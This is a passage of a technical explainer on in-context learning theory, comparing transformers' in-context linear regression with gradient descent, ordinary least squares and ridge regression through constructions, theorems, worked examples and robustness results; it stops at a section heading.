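# Do transformers implement gradient descent or least squares when they learn in context? The theories and the evidence from robustness tests

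## What does it mean for a transformer to run a learning algorithm on its prompt?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and they then stay fixed while people use the model. A transformer can still pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, describe a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and then ends with "chien"; a language model continues with "dog". Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-3, called this ability in-context learning. They typically gave the model 10 to 100 worked examples and never updated its weights. The worked examples are called demonstrations, and the final input, whose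 output the model has to supply, is called the query.

Learning in a neural network normally means changing the weights, but in-context learning happens while the weights stay fixed. One family of theories explains this by supposing that the weights encode a learning algorithm, which the model runs on the demonstrations in each prompt. The two main candidates are gradient descent and ordinary least squares. Linear regression is a better test of this idea than translation because its correct answers are known, whereas nobody knows the correct algorithm for learning French from three words. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats linear regression as a nontrivial test despite its simplicity.

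### The test bed

Most of the research uses a set-up that Garg and colleagues introduced. For each prompt, the experimenters draw a new vector w with 20 independent Gaussian coordinates. This vector is the prompt's hidden rule and is unrelated to the transformer's weights. They draw the inputs x₁, x₂, … from the same kind of Gaussian, compute each label as yᵢ = w·xᵢ with no noise, and write the pairs into the prompt as demonstrations. The prompt ends with a query input x, for which the model has to output w·x. Since w has only 20 coordinates, 40 demonstrations are more than enough to determine it exactly.

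Garg and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights on this task from scratch. They sampled 64 new prompts at each of 500,000 training steps, about 32 million in all, and penalised the squared error of the model's predictions after no demonstrations, after one, after two, and so on. Then they froze the weights and tested the model on new draws of w.

The details vary between papers. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) keeps the 20 dimensions and 40 demonstrations. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses 8 dimensions for its main comparison. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses 10 dimensions, 10 demonstrations and inputs spread uniformly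 between −1 and 1. All of them train the model on the same task they test, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text.

Like a transformer, a textbook algorithm can take demonstrations and a query and return a number. For this reason, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) counts ordinary least squares itself as an in-context learner. Researchers can therefore give the same prompt to a transformer and an algorithm and compare the two numbers.

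### Inside the model

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in its prompt. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is a running sum that starts as an encoding of the input at that position. Each layer reads the sum so far and adds its result to it.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a key, a value and an attention query (distinct from the prompt's query) from each position's vector. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's attention query with the key of each position it can attend to. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream. A layer consists of several heads followed by an MLP, a small network that works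 on each position separately. Layer normalisation also rescales the vectors.

A linear transformer has no softmax, no MLP and no layer normalisation. The raw dot products are the weights in the sum, so they can be negative or very large, and doubling a key doubles the contribution of its value. Because only sums and products remain, a mathematician can write out what a single layer computes and compare it with an algorithm term by term, which nobody can do for a 12-layer standard transformer. The two kinds of model also usually receive the prompt in different formats. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, the linear transformer gets each input and its label together in one position, while the standard transformer gets them in alternating positions, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

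### The algorithms

Write N for the number of demonstrations, X for the matrix whose rows are their inputs, and y for the column of their labels. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the vector that minimises the sum of squared errors on the demonstrations:

w_OLS = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

If there are fewer demonstrations than dimensions, the inverse does not exist and infinitely many vectors fit perfectly. OLS then takes the shortest of them.

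Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on long vectors to the sum of squared errors, which gives

w_ridge = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

The penalty is useful when the labels are noisy. If w is drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero and the noise is also Gaussian, ridge regression has the lowest possible expected squared error when λ equals the noise variance divided by the variance of w's coordinates. It is then the Bayes-optimal predictor. Akyürek and colleagues point out that this predictor becomes OLS as the noise goes to zero.

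Gradient descent reaches its answer in steps. It starts from some vector, here always zero, and repeatedly moves a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For the loss that von Oswald and colleagues use, half the mean squared error, a step of size η is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − (η/N) Σᵢ (wₖ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

From w₀ = 0 the first step lands on (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. One-step gradient descent stops there and predicts

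ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query)

This is a sum of labels, each multiplied by the dot product of its input with the query. A linear attention head also computes a sum of values multiplied by dot products, which made gradient descent a natural hypothesis. OLS seems less natural for a transformer because it involves inverting a matrix, which requires division. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) starts from this difficulty.

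The two candidates are closely related, because gradient descent can converge to the OLS solution. Each step multiplies the remaining error along a given direction by 1 − ηs, where s measures how much the demonstration inputs vary along that direction (formally, s is an eigenvalue of XᵀX/N). If the step size η is below 2 divided by the largest s, this factor lies between −1 and 1 wherever s is positive, and the error shrinks to zero. *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) gives the k-th iterate in closed form and shows that its limit is the OLS formula. Gradient descent never changes the weights along directions in which the inputs do not vary. If it starts at zero, it therefore converges to the perfect fit with the smallest norm, which is the OLS solution, while starting elsewhere can leave an extra term, as the textbook *Mathematical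 theory of deep learning* (2024) explains.

So OLS is the result of running gradient descent to convergence, and the theories disagree largely about how far the transformer runs it. Ridge regression is closely related to stopping gradient descent early. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, stopped at time t, has an expected error at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = N/t. Both methods shrink the least-squares solution most along the directions in which the inputs vary least, so a researcher who finds that a transformer's predictions resemble ridge regression may have trouble ruling out gradient descent that stopped early.

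### A worked example

Suppose a prompt contains three two-dimensional demonstrations: the input (1,0) with label 1, (0,1) with label 2, and (1,1) with label 3. The query is (2,1). The hidden rule is w = (1,2), so the correct answer is 4.

For OLS, XᵀX has rows (2,1) and (1,2), and Xᵀy is (4,5). Solving the normal equations gives weights of exactly (1,2) and a prediction of 4. For gradient descent with step size 1, the first step averages the products of label and input, which gives weights of (4,5)/3, or about (1.33, 1.67). The prediction for the query is then 4.33. The errors on the three demonstrations are 1/3, −1/3 and 0, so the second step subtracts (1/9, −1/9) from the weights.

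| Method | Estimate of w | Prediction for (2,1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent, 1 step | (1.33, 1.67) | 4.33 |
| Gradient descent, 2 steps | (1.22, 1.78) | 4.22 |
| Gradient descent, 3 steps | (1.15, 1.85) | 4.15 |
| Gradient descent, 10 steps | (1.01, 1.99) | 4.01 |
| OLS | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (0.88, 1.38) | 3.13 |

The inputs vary most along the direction (1,1), where s = 1, so one step of size 1 removes all the error there. Along (1,−1), s = 1/3, so each step leaves two thirds of the error. After k ≥ 1 steps, the prediction is 4 + ½(2/3)ᵏ.

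Gradient descent converges faster in this example than on the standard test bed, which has 40 Gaussian demonstrations in 20 dimensions. There, according to random matrix theory, the values of s range very roughly from 0.1 to 3. Even with the best constant step size, plain gradient descent then needs dozens of steps to shrink the slowest part of the error a hundredfold, so it is still far from OLS after one step, or even twelve.

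### Three claims inside "implements"

The sentence "transformers implement gradient descent" can make at least three different claims, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The expressivity claim is that some setting of the weights would make a transformer compute the algorithm, which can be proved without training a model. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers can carry out a gradient step on a single demonstration, using vectors whose size grows in proportion to the dimension d. They proved the same for an update that adds one demonstration to a ridge regression solution, using vectors that grow with d². They describe these as bounds on what suffices to ["implement (though not necessarily learn)"] each algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single linear attention layer can carry out a full gradient step over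 all demonstrations, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* constructs weights with which linear attention computes a least squares solution directly. Since one architecture can express all of these algorithms, expressivity proofs don't show which one a trained transformer uses.

The behavioural claim is that a trained model's outputs match the algorithm's on a given set of prompts, which the claim must specify. Akyürek and colleagues measure this with the squared prediction difference, which is the squared gap between the two predictors' answers, averaged over many prompts. They acknowledge that the measure ignores how either predictor arrived at its answer. It is also stricter than comparing error rates. Garg and colleagues found that their model's error is comparable to that of OLS, but two predictors can have the same average error and make different predictions.

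The mechanistic claim is that the model's internal steps are the steps of the algorithm. If a transformer ran gradient descent on the worked example, we would hope to find (1.33, 1.67) encoded somewhere in its residual stream, and (1.22, 1.78) further on. The output alone cannot establish this, because the model could reach 4 in many ways. It could invert XᵀX or take twenty gradient steps. It could also use the fact that the query is twice the first input plus the second, and add up the labels in the same proportions without ever representing w. Evidence for a mechanism therefore has to come from the weights or the activations. In their section titles, von Oswald and colleagues separate the claim that linear attention "can" emulate gradient descent from the claim that trained transformers "do" mimic it. They also object that training may never find weights like those Akyürek and colleagues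 construct.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) criticize the literature for moving between two hypotheses. The first is that weights exist with which a transformer learns a given task in context by gradient descent. The second is that any transformer pretrained on natural data learns in context this way. They argue that evidence for the first is too weak to support the second, which is the claim about real language models.

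### Agreement on ordinary prompts

Experimenters train a model to minimize squared error on the prompts they sample. On noiseless Gaussian prompts, OLS has the smallest expected squared error of any predictor. A well-trained model will therefore agree with OLS on such prompts whatever its internal computation, so the agreement mostly shows that training worked.

Training does not directly constrain the model's output on prompts unlike those it was trained on. A Gaussian input in 20 dimensions typically has a length of about 4.5, and practically none of the billion or so inputs in 32 million training prompts will be longer than 10. The model's output on an input of length 50 therefore depends on whatever method it happened to learn.

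Different predictors can agree on every prompt in the test bed and still disagree on other prompts. For example, a rule that solves for w from the first 20 demonstrations and ignores the other 20 makes the same predictions as OLS on noiseless prompts, since both recover w exactly. In the worked example, the equivalent rule uses the first two demonstrations, ignores the third, and correctly predicts 4. If the third label were 6 instead of 3, the rule would still predict 4, while OLS would predict 7 and one-step gradient descent would predict 7.33.

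Rescaling the data distinguishes the algorithms even when every label is correct. If we double the inputs and labels of the three demonstrations, (2,0) has label 2, (0,2) has label 4 and (2,2) has label 6. The hidden rule is still (1,2), and OLS still answers 4 for the query (2,1). One gradient step of size 1 gives 17.33, and further steps increase the error because the step size exceeds the limit for convergence.

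In robustness tests, researchers search for such prompts by drawing inputs and labels from a new distribution or by letting an attacker alter some of the demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues reason that if two predictors are similar, the same manipulated prompts should fool both.

Shen and colleagues define an algorithm as equivalent to in-context learning only if the outputs match for every choice of demonstrations and query from the task. One reproducible disagreement in these tests therefore refutes equivalence, but no finite number of agreements can prove it. Refuting equivalence also reveals little about what the transformer does instead. Anwar and colleagues concede that their comparison is not mechanistic, and that the differences they observe might come from different parameter settings of one underlying algorithm. In the worked example, for example, changing the step size from 1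 to ½ changes the prediction of one-step gradient descent from 4.33 to 2.17.

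## Do linear transformers learn gradient descent?

Von Oswald and colleagues found weights that make a linear attention head perform exactly one step of gradient descent, then trained linear transformers to see whether they would learn those weights. Single-layer models do, and several theorems now explain why. Deeper models learn to do better than plain gradient descent.

### A gradient step written as attention weights

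In the construction, each demonstration occupies one position, and the vector at that position is the input followed by the label, (xᵢ, yᵢ). The query occupies the last position as (x_query, 0), with a zero in the slot where its label would go. Four matrices define the head. Three of them produce the key, the attention query and the value from a position's vector, and the fourth, the projection matrix, acts on the weighted sum of values before the head adds it to the residual stream. For gradient descent that starts from zero, the settings are:

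| Matrix | Setting | Result for a vector (x, y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key and query, W_K = W_Q | identity on the input, zero on the label | (x, 0) |
| Value, W_V | zero on the input, −1 on the label | (0, −y) |
| Projection, P | η/N times the identity | (ηx/N, ηy/N) |

The key of position i and the attention query of position j then have the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ. The head multiplies this by the value −yᵢ, sums over the demonstrations and scales the result by η/N. The inputs stay as they were, and the label slot of position j changes to

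yⱼ ← yⱼ − (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

The subtracted term is the one-step gradient descent prediction for xⱼ. The query's slot started at zero, so it now holds the negative of the query's prediction, and multiplying by −1 at the end gives the answer.

The worked example has demonstrations (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), with labels 1, 2 and 3, and a step size of 1. The query (2,1) has dot products 2, 1 and 3 with the three inputs. The head computes (1×2 + 2×1 + 3×3)/3 = 13/3, or about 4.33, which equals the prediction after one gradient step.

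The layer also updates the demonstrations' label slots, so layers can be stacked. After the first layer, the three slots hold −1/3, 1/3 and 0, the labels minus their predicted values. A second layer with the same weights computes the same sum over these leftover errors and moves the query's slot from −4.33 to −4.22, which is the negative of the prediction after two gradient steps.

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, found the original account of multi-layer transformers unclear and proved by induction that, after layer l, each demonstration's slot holds yⱼ − w⁽ˡ⁾·xⱼ, where w⁽ˡ⁾ is the l-th iterate of gradient descent. They also keep the query from attending to itself, because its slot no longer holds zero from the second layer on, and the head would otherwise use the unfinished prediction as another label.

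A model with these weights runs gradient descent exactly, but the residual stream at every position contains only the errors left by its estimate of w, not the estimate itself. This matters to anyone looking for the algorithm inside a trained model.

### Trained weights against constructed weights

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on their usual task. As a control, they used a second layer with the constructed weights and tuned its only free parameter, the step size, on 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, the two layers' predictions agreed almost perfectly, and so did the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query. For a linear predictor, these derivatives are the regression weights it has in effect estimated.

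The researchers also compared the weights of the trained layer with those of the constructed one, which provides mechanistic evidence for the one-layer case. Only the products PW_V and W_KᵀW_Q matter, and the output stays the same if one product is multiplied by a constant and the other is divided by it. After they corrected for this scaling, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either.

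The trained layer also matches gradient descent outside the training distribution. When von Oswald and colleagues widened the range of the inputs or scaled up w, the loss of both methods rose together. Gradient descent fails on wider inputs because its step size, tuned for inputs between −1 and 1, is too large for them, and the trained layer has the same problem. In another test, they applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained to be applied only once. Both methods diverged, but when each update was scaled by 0.75, both lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps.

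All of this assumes that an input and its label share a position. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with inputs and labels in alternating positions, as a standard transformer receives them. It matched one gradient step rather than two, and took roughly ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring position. They interpret this as the first layer copying each label into the same position as its input, so that the second layer can take the gradient step. They could get the model to train only with softmax attention in the first layer.

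Softmax makes the gradient step harder to implement, though. A single head could not match one gradient step, but with two heads, the unwanted parts of the attention scores largely cancelled and most of the gap closed. Layer normalisation also lowered performance and weakened the agreement with gradient descent.

### Deeper models and GD++

The construction suggests that a trained model with K layers should perform like K steps of gradient descent. The models that von Oswald and colleagues trained performed better than K steps of gradient descent, even when its step sizes were tuned. Their predictions resembled those of plain gradient descent early in training but became less similar later.

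A linear attention layer only adds and multiplies, so its output is a polynomial of degree at most three in the numbers in the prompt. One gradient step from zero also has degree three, because it multiplies a label, an input and the query. Two layers can produce terms up to degree nine, while two gradient steps need only degree five. Training can therefore lower a two-layer model's loss by using capacity that plain gradient descent leaves unused.

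The trained models also change the inputs, which the construction leaves unchanged. Along with taking the gradient step, each layer replaces every input x with (I − γXᵀX)x, where γ is a number set during training. Von Oswald and colleagues call this combination GD++.

Each eigenvalue v of XᵀX measures how much the inputs vary along one direction. The transformation changes v to v(1 − γv)². With γ = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 5 drops to 1.25, while one of 0.5 drops to 0.45, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to less than 3. The smaller ratio speeds up convergence, because the direction with the most variation limits the step size.

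Von Oswald and colleagues also note that the transformation resembles the first terms of a Neumann series, which approximates the inverse of a matrix by adding up matrix powers. OLS uses the inverse of XᵀX, so GD++ moves the model partway from gradient descent to OLS.

The evidence is stronger for a model that applied one layer twice than for one with five separate layers. In the first model, GD++ with a tuned η and γ matched the predictions almost perfectly, and averaging the trained and constructed weights again left the loss unchanged. In the five-layer model, GD++ needed a separate η and γ for each layer, ten numbers in total. The predictions still agreed closely, but averaging the weights raised the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that their scaling correction is too crude for this case. They may well be right, but the evidence that the five-layer model implements GD++ still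 comes mostly from its outputs.

### Where training ends for one layer

We can work out exactly which predictor a single layer should learn. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, w has independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the labels contain no noise, and every training prompt has N demonstrations.

A linear attention layer can form several kinds of sums over the demonstrations. Some contain squared labels, or products of inputs without any label. If w becomes −w, every label and the correct answer change sign, but these sums don't. They carry no information about the sign of the answer, so on average they can only add error. What remains is a prediction of the form

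ŷ = x_queryᵀ A (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

where the layer's weights determine the matrix A. Write S for the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the demonstrations. Since yᵢ = w·xᵢ, the average of yᵢxᵢ is Sw, so the layer predicts x_queryᵀASw and the correct answer is x_queryᵀw. Averaging the squared difference over w, the demonstrations and the query, and setting its derivative with respect to A to zero, gives

A E[S²] = E[S]

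For Gaussian inputs, E[S] = Λ and E[S²] = (1 + 1/N)Λ² + (tr Λ/N)Λ, where tr Λ is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. The second expression equals ΛΓ, with

Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N) I

and so the best A is Γ⁻¹. On a test prompt with M demonstrations, the optimal layer predicts

ŷ = x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero, with the fixed matrix Γ⁻¹ as the preconditioner. If Λ is the identity, Γ is a multiple of the identity, and the step is plain gradient descent. The matrix is needed when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. On a long prompt, a plain step of size 1 predicts roughly x_queryᵀΛw, so a direction with four times the variance of another gets four times the weight, when the two should be weighted equally.

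*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proved that these weights are a global minimum of the training loss. The loss is not convex, so training is not guaranteed to reach that minimum.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* gives that guarantee under some conditions. The proof uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the transformer's own weights with infinitely small steps, and it assumes an unlimited supply of training prompts. The initial weights must be small, with the value and projection matrices together acting only on the label, and the key and query matrices together acting only on the inputs, through a random matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Training then converges to Γ⁻¹. This initialisation already has zeros in most of the places where the final weights have them, and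 the paper leaves open whether training converges from other random starting points. Von Oswald and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary training reaches the same solution.

OLS has almost the same formula. If S has an inverse, OLS predicts x_queryᵀS⁻¹ times the same average of yᵢxᵢ. It computes S⁻¹ from the prompt, whereas the trained layer uses Γ⁻¹, which was fixed during training. With long prompts like those seen in training, Γ⁻¹ and S⁻¹ are close, so the two methods nearly agree. Their predictions diverge when the covariance of the inputs changes, because the layer still uses Γ⁻¹.

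### Why the trained layer predicts too little

With 20 dimensions, 40 demonstrations and identity covariance, Γ = (1 + 1/40 + 20/40) I = 1.525 I. The average of S is the identity, so for a given query the layer predicts on average 1/1.525 = 0.656 of the correct answer, even though the data is noiseless and determines w exactly.

The shrinkage follows from the limits of a single step. The vector Sw equals w on average, but S varies from prompt to prompt because 40 random inputs don't spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The expected squared length of Sw is 1.525 times that of w. If the layer multiplies Sw by a number c, its expected squared error, as a fraction of the squared length of w, is

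1.525c² − 2c + 1

With c = 1, the prediction is right on average, and the error is 0.525. The error is lowest, at 0.344, when c = 1/1.525. This smaller c reduces the random part of the error by more than it adds in bias.

The expected squared length of w is 20, so the best single layer has a mean squared error of about 6.9, compared with 20 for always predicting zero and 0 for OLS. One linear layer and the single gradient step it matches are therefore both poor predictors, and we shouldn't expect the match to extend to a 12-layer transformer whose error on the same task is close to that of OLS.

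As the test prompt's length M grows, the layer's mean squared error levels off at about 2.4, because S approaches the identity but the layer still multiplies by 0.656, the right factor for 40 demonstrations. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* shows more generally that the excess error over the best linear predictor has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/M and the other in proportion to 1/N², where N is the length of the training prompts, so a longer test prompt reduces only the first.

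### How much of this is due to the architecture?

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved a version of the one-layer result for noisy labels. With identity covariance, every global minimum of the loss implements one plain gradient step. They give the step size as a ratio of two expectations, one of which involves the ridge regression solution. For Gaussian noise of variance σ² it works out to

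η = 1 / (1 + (d + 1 + σ²)/N)

in the notation where the step averages over N demonstrations. Without noise this is the 0.656 from above. With σ² = 20, which is as much variance as the signal itself has, it drops to 0.494.

For skewed inputs, Mahankali and colleagues find that the preconditioner is Λ⁻¹, up to the step size, while Ahn and colleagues find Γ⁻¹. The preconditioners differ because Mahankali and colleagues draw w from a Gaussian with covariance Λ⁻¹, so that every direction contributes equally to the labels, while Ahn and colleagues draw it with identity covariance. The learned algorithm therefore depends on the distribution of tasks as well as the distribution of inputs.

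Mahankali and colleagues also show that the best single layer still performs one step of gradient descent for *linear* regression when the labels come from a random neural network, which is nonlinear. This holds if the inputs are standard Gaussian and the distribution over these functions stays the same when one rotates the inputs or flips the sign of the output. They attribute the result to the architecture, which cannot exploit richer structure in the labels.

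I think this is evidence against a strong reading of the one-layer theorems. Once symmetry has removed the useless sums, every remaining setting of the weights is a preconditioned gradient step. Training can only choose the preconditioning matrix, so the layer could not have learned least squares instead. Mahankali and colleagues make the same point about ridge regression, the Bayes-optimal predictor for their data. Ridge regression requires an inverse that depends on the prompt, which a single layer cannot compute.

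A similar restriction limits the theorems for deeper models. Ahn and colleagues first consider L layers in which most of the weights must be zero, so that each layer can only change the labels. They show that any such model runs L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a different matrix allowed at each step, so the restriction itself rules out everything except gradient methods. For two layers, standard Gaussian inputs and symmetric matrices, they prove that the best of these models uses diagonal matrices, which give each coordinate its own step size.

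Ahn and colleagues then relax the restriction so that layers can also transform the inputs, and analyse critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero. For inputs with identity covariance, one of these points corresponds to GD++, which gives the algorithm some support beyond the fits of von Oswald and colleagues. However, a critical point need not be a minimum. Mahankali and colleagues also note that, for the restricted models, the proof finds weights where the gradient is arbitrarily small but does not show that it is exactly zero anywhere. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, three-layer models reached weights with the predicted structure, where the loss was close to zero.

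The result is stronger for looped models, which apply one layer repeatedly. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* proves that a linear looped transformer at the global minimum of its training loss performs several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, and that gradient flow on this loss converges fast. But a looped model resembles an iterative algorithm by design because it reuses one set of weights, so the proof doesn't show what a model with separate layers will learn.

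### Tasks that have something in common

The theorems so far assume that w averages to zero over tasks, which makes zero a sensible starting point for gradient descent. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) lets w vary around a nonzero mean β*, so that all tasks share a component, and adds a linear MLP after the attention layer.

With the MLP, the best model performs one preconditioned gradient step from a learned vector β. It can therefore use what the tasks have in common before it processes any demonstrations, and its error does not depend on the size of β*, the mean of the task vectors. Attention alone cannot do this. With 20 dimensions, 40 demonstrations and a β* of 10 in every coordinate, the paper's lower bound implies that a single attention layer has a mean squared error at least 32 higher than the model with the MLP.

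Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in six-layer GPT-2 models:

| Mean of w | Loss with MLP layers | Loss without MLP layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 in every coordinate | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 10 in every coordinate | 0.013 | 8.871 |

So starting at zero comes from the usual test setup and is not a general property of in-context learning. A model trained on tasks like these still takes a gradient step, but comparing it with gradient descent from zero would lead us to wrongly reject the hypothesis that it implements gradient descent.

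### What a causal mask does

In the constructions above, demonstrations can attend to one another in both directions. GPT-style models use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. With a single layer, the mask does not change the query's prediction, because the query comes last and can attend to every demonstration. From the second layer on, the mask affects the prediction because the prediction depends on the errors stored with the early demonstrations, and those errors come from estimates based on very little data.

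Ding and colleagues worked out that if one keeps von Oswald and colleagues' weights, adds the mask and stacks more and more layers, the model converges to the result of online gradient descent instead of OLS. Online gradient descent here goes through the demonstrations once, in order, and after each one changes w just enough to fit that demonstration exactly.

The order of the demonstrations then affects the answer. In the worked example, the order (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) leads to w = (1,2) and the correct prediction of 4. If we swap the last two demonstrations, the estimate goes from (1,0) to (2,1) to (2,2), which predicts 6. Reordering the demonstrations does not change the answer from OLS or ordinary gradient descent.

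In Ding and colleagues' simulations with 16 dimensions and 40 demonstrations, the masked model's squared error stayed above 0.1 however many layers they added, while the unmasked model's error kept shrinking. On noiseless inputs centred on zero, the masked model eventually approached the right answer but needed more than 100 demonstrations to bring the error below 0.01.

These simulations use constructed weights, and training might find better ones for a masked model, so Ding and colleagues also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on linear regression. The error was 0.016 with the mask and 0.0025 without it. The mask evidently raises the error after training too, but the gap alone doesn't show that the masked model runs online gradient descent. It does mean that a masked model would need different weights from the constructed ones to match gradient descent layer by layer.

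### Varying noise and closed-form least squares

The best step size depends on the noise, so no fixed step size is best for all prompts when their noise levels differ. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) trained linear transformers on such prompts and proved that each layer still performs a variant of preconditioned gradient descent on an implicit regression problem. But the trained models also rescaled their updates according to the noise level and used momentum, which carries part of one update into the next. If the rescaling depends on the prompt, the method is no longer gradient descent with a preconditioner fixed in training. It still belongs to the same broad family, and whether to call it gradient descent is partly a matter of definition.

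Closed-form constructions of least squares, such as the one in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, raise a different objection because they skip the iterations. A plain linear transformer with a fixed number of layers can only compute polynomials in the prompt's numbers, but the OLS formula requires division. Even in one dimension, the estimate is Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ², which no polynomial equals on every prompt. An exact solution therefore has to get the division from somewhere else, such as a normalisation step or a prompt format that already includes part of the calculation. An approximate solution can build up the inverse from powers of XᵀX, as GD++ begins to do.

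Such a construction doesn't contradict the one-layer theorems, which describe the weights that minimise the loss for a particular architecture and prompt format. It shows only that a transformer can implement least squares, just as von Oswald and colleagues' construction showed only that one can implement gradient descent, before they compared it with trained weights.

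## Do the predictions of standard transformers match least squares?

Garg and colleagues divide squared errors by the number of dimensions, so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. On this scale, the best single linear attention layer has an error of 0.34 on the standard test bed, while their 12-layer GPT-2 model has an error of 0.0006. The standard transformer does much better than a single gradient step, but we can't infer from its low error how it computes its predictions.

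### Error on ordinary prompts

Garg and colleagues compared their model with OLS and two cruder predictors. One averages the labels of the demonstrations nearest to the query. The other estimates w as the average of yᵢxᵢ, which is exactly where one gradient step of size 1 from zero ends up. Both did far worse than the transformer. Even with the best step size for each prompt length, which the formula for the optimal linear layer gives us, one gradient step stays far behind:

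| Demonstrations | Transformer | OLS | One gradient step, best step size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.34 |

Fewer than 20 demonstrations don't fully determine w. OLS recovers the part of w that lies in the span of the inputs, and its expected error with k demonstrations is 1 − k/20. The transformer's error is close to this. Garg and colleagues also took the derivative of the transformer's prediction with respect to the query. Over 1,280 random prompts, this derivative pointed almost exactly along the part of w that OLS recovers.

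The researchers trained the model on a curriculum of problems that started easy and became harder. At first only 5 of the 20 input coordinates were nonzero and each prompt had 11 input-output pairs. Every 2,000 steps the researchers added one coordinate and two pairs, so the model reached the full problem after about 30,000 of its 500,000 steps. In 20 dimensions the curriculum sped up training, but a model trained without it was about as accurate and as robust. In 50 dimensions the loss barely decreased in 500,000 steps without a curriculum.

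The transformer computes something from the demonstrations that works for vectors it has never seen, rather than looking up the closest of its 32 million training vectors. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of those vectors would give an error of around 0.2, which is higher than the model's. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct vectors. Its error was close to the original model's, although the best of those 10,000 vectors would give an error of around 0.5.

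### Agreement with particular algorithms

Akyürek and colleagues measured the squared difference between two predictors' predictions and also compared the weights implied by those predictions. To find a predictor's weights, they collected its answers to many queries after the same demonstrations and found the linear function that best fits those answers. Comparing the weights can reveal that two predictors have in effect estimated different vectors.

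Their main model had 16 layers and solved noiseless problems in 8 dimensions. For almost any number of demonstrations, it differed from OLS by less than 0.01 on both measures. Ridge regression, nearest neighbours, one step of gradient descent and one pass of stochastic gradient descent (which updates after each demonstration) matched the model less closely. This held even with fewer than 8 demonstrations, where many vectors fit the demonstrations and OLS takes the shortest.

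The comparison leaves out gradient descent run to convergence, which would have matched the transformer as well as OLS did. The result is therefore evidence against the transformer implementing a single gradient step, but not against gradient descent in general.

Akyürek and colleagues then added noise to the labels. They varied the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of w's coordinates and measured how far the transformer's predictions were from OLS and from ridge regression with several penalties. The differences below are averages over prompts with fewer demonstrations than dimensions, in units of 0.00001:

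| Algorithm | Ratio 0 | Ratio 1/16 | Ratio 1/9 | Ratio 1/4 | Ratio 4/9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLS | 1.25 | 13.4 | 39.6 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/16 | 11.0 | 3.29 | 11.2 | 82.4 | 292 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/9 | 34.9 | 9.65 | 3.86 | 45.0 | 215 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/4 | 169 | 86.4 | 43.9 | 3.30 | 68.1 |
| Ridge, λ = 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75.2 | 6.10 |

In every column, the algorithm closest to the transformer is the one whose λ equals the ratio. When the ratio is 4/9, for instance, ridge regression with λ = 4/9 is almost 70 times closer to the transformer than OLS is.

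### Why a Bayes-optimal predictor would match too

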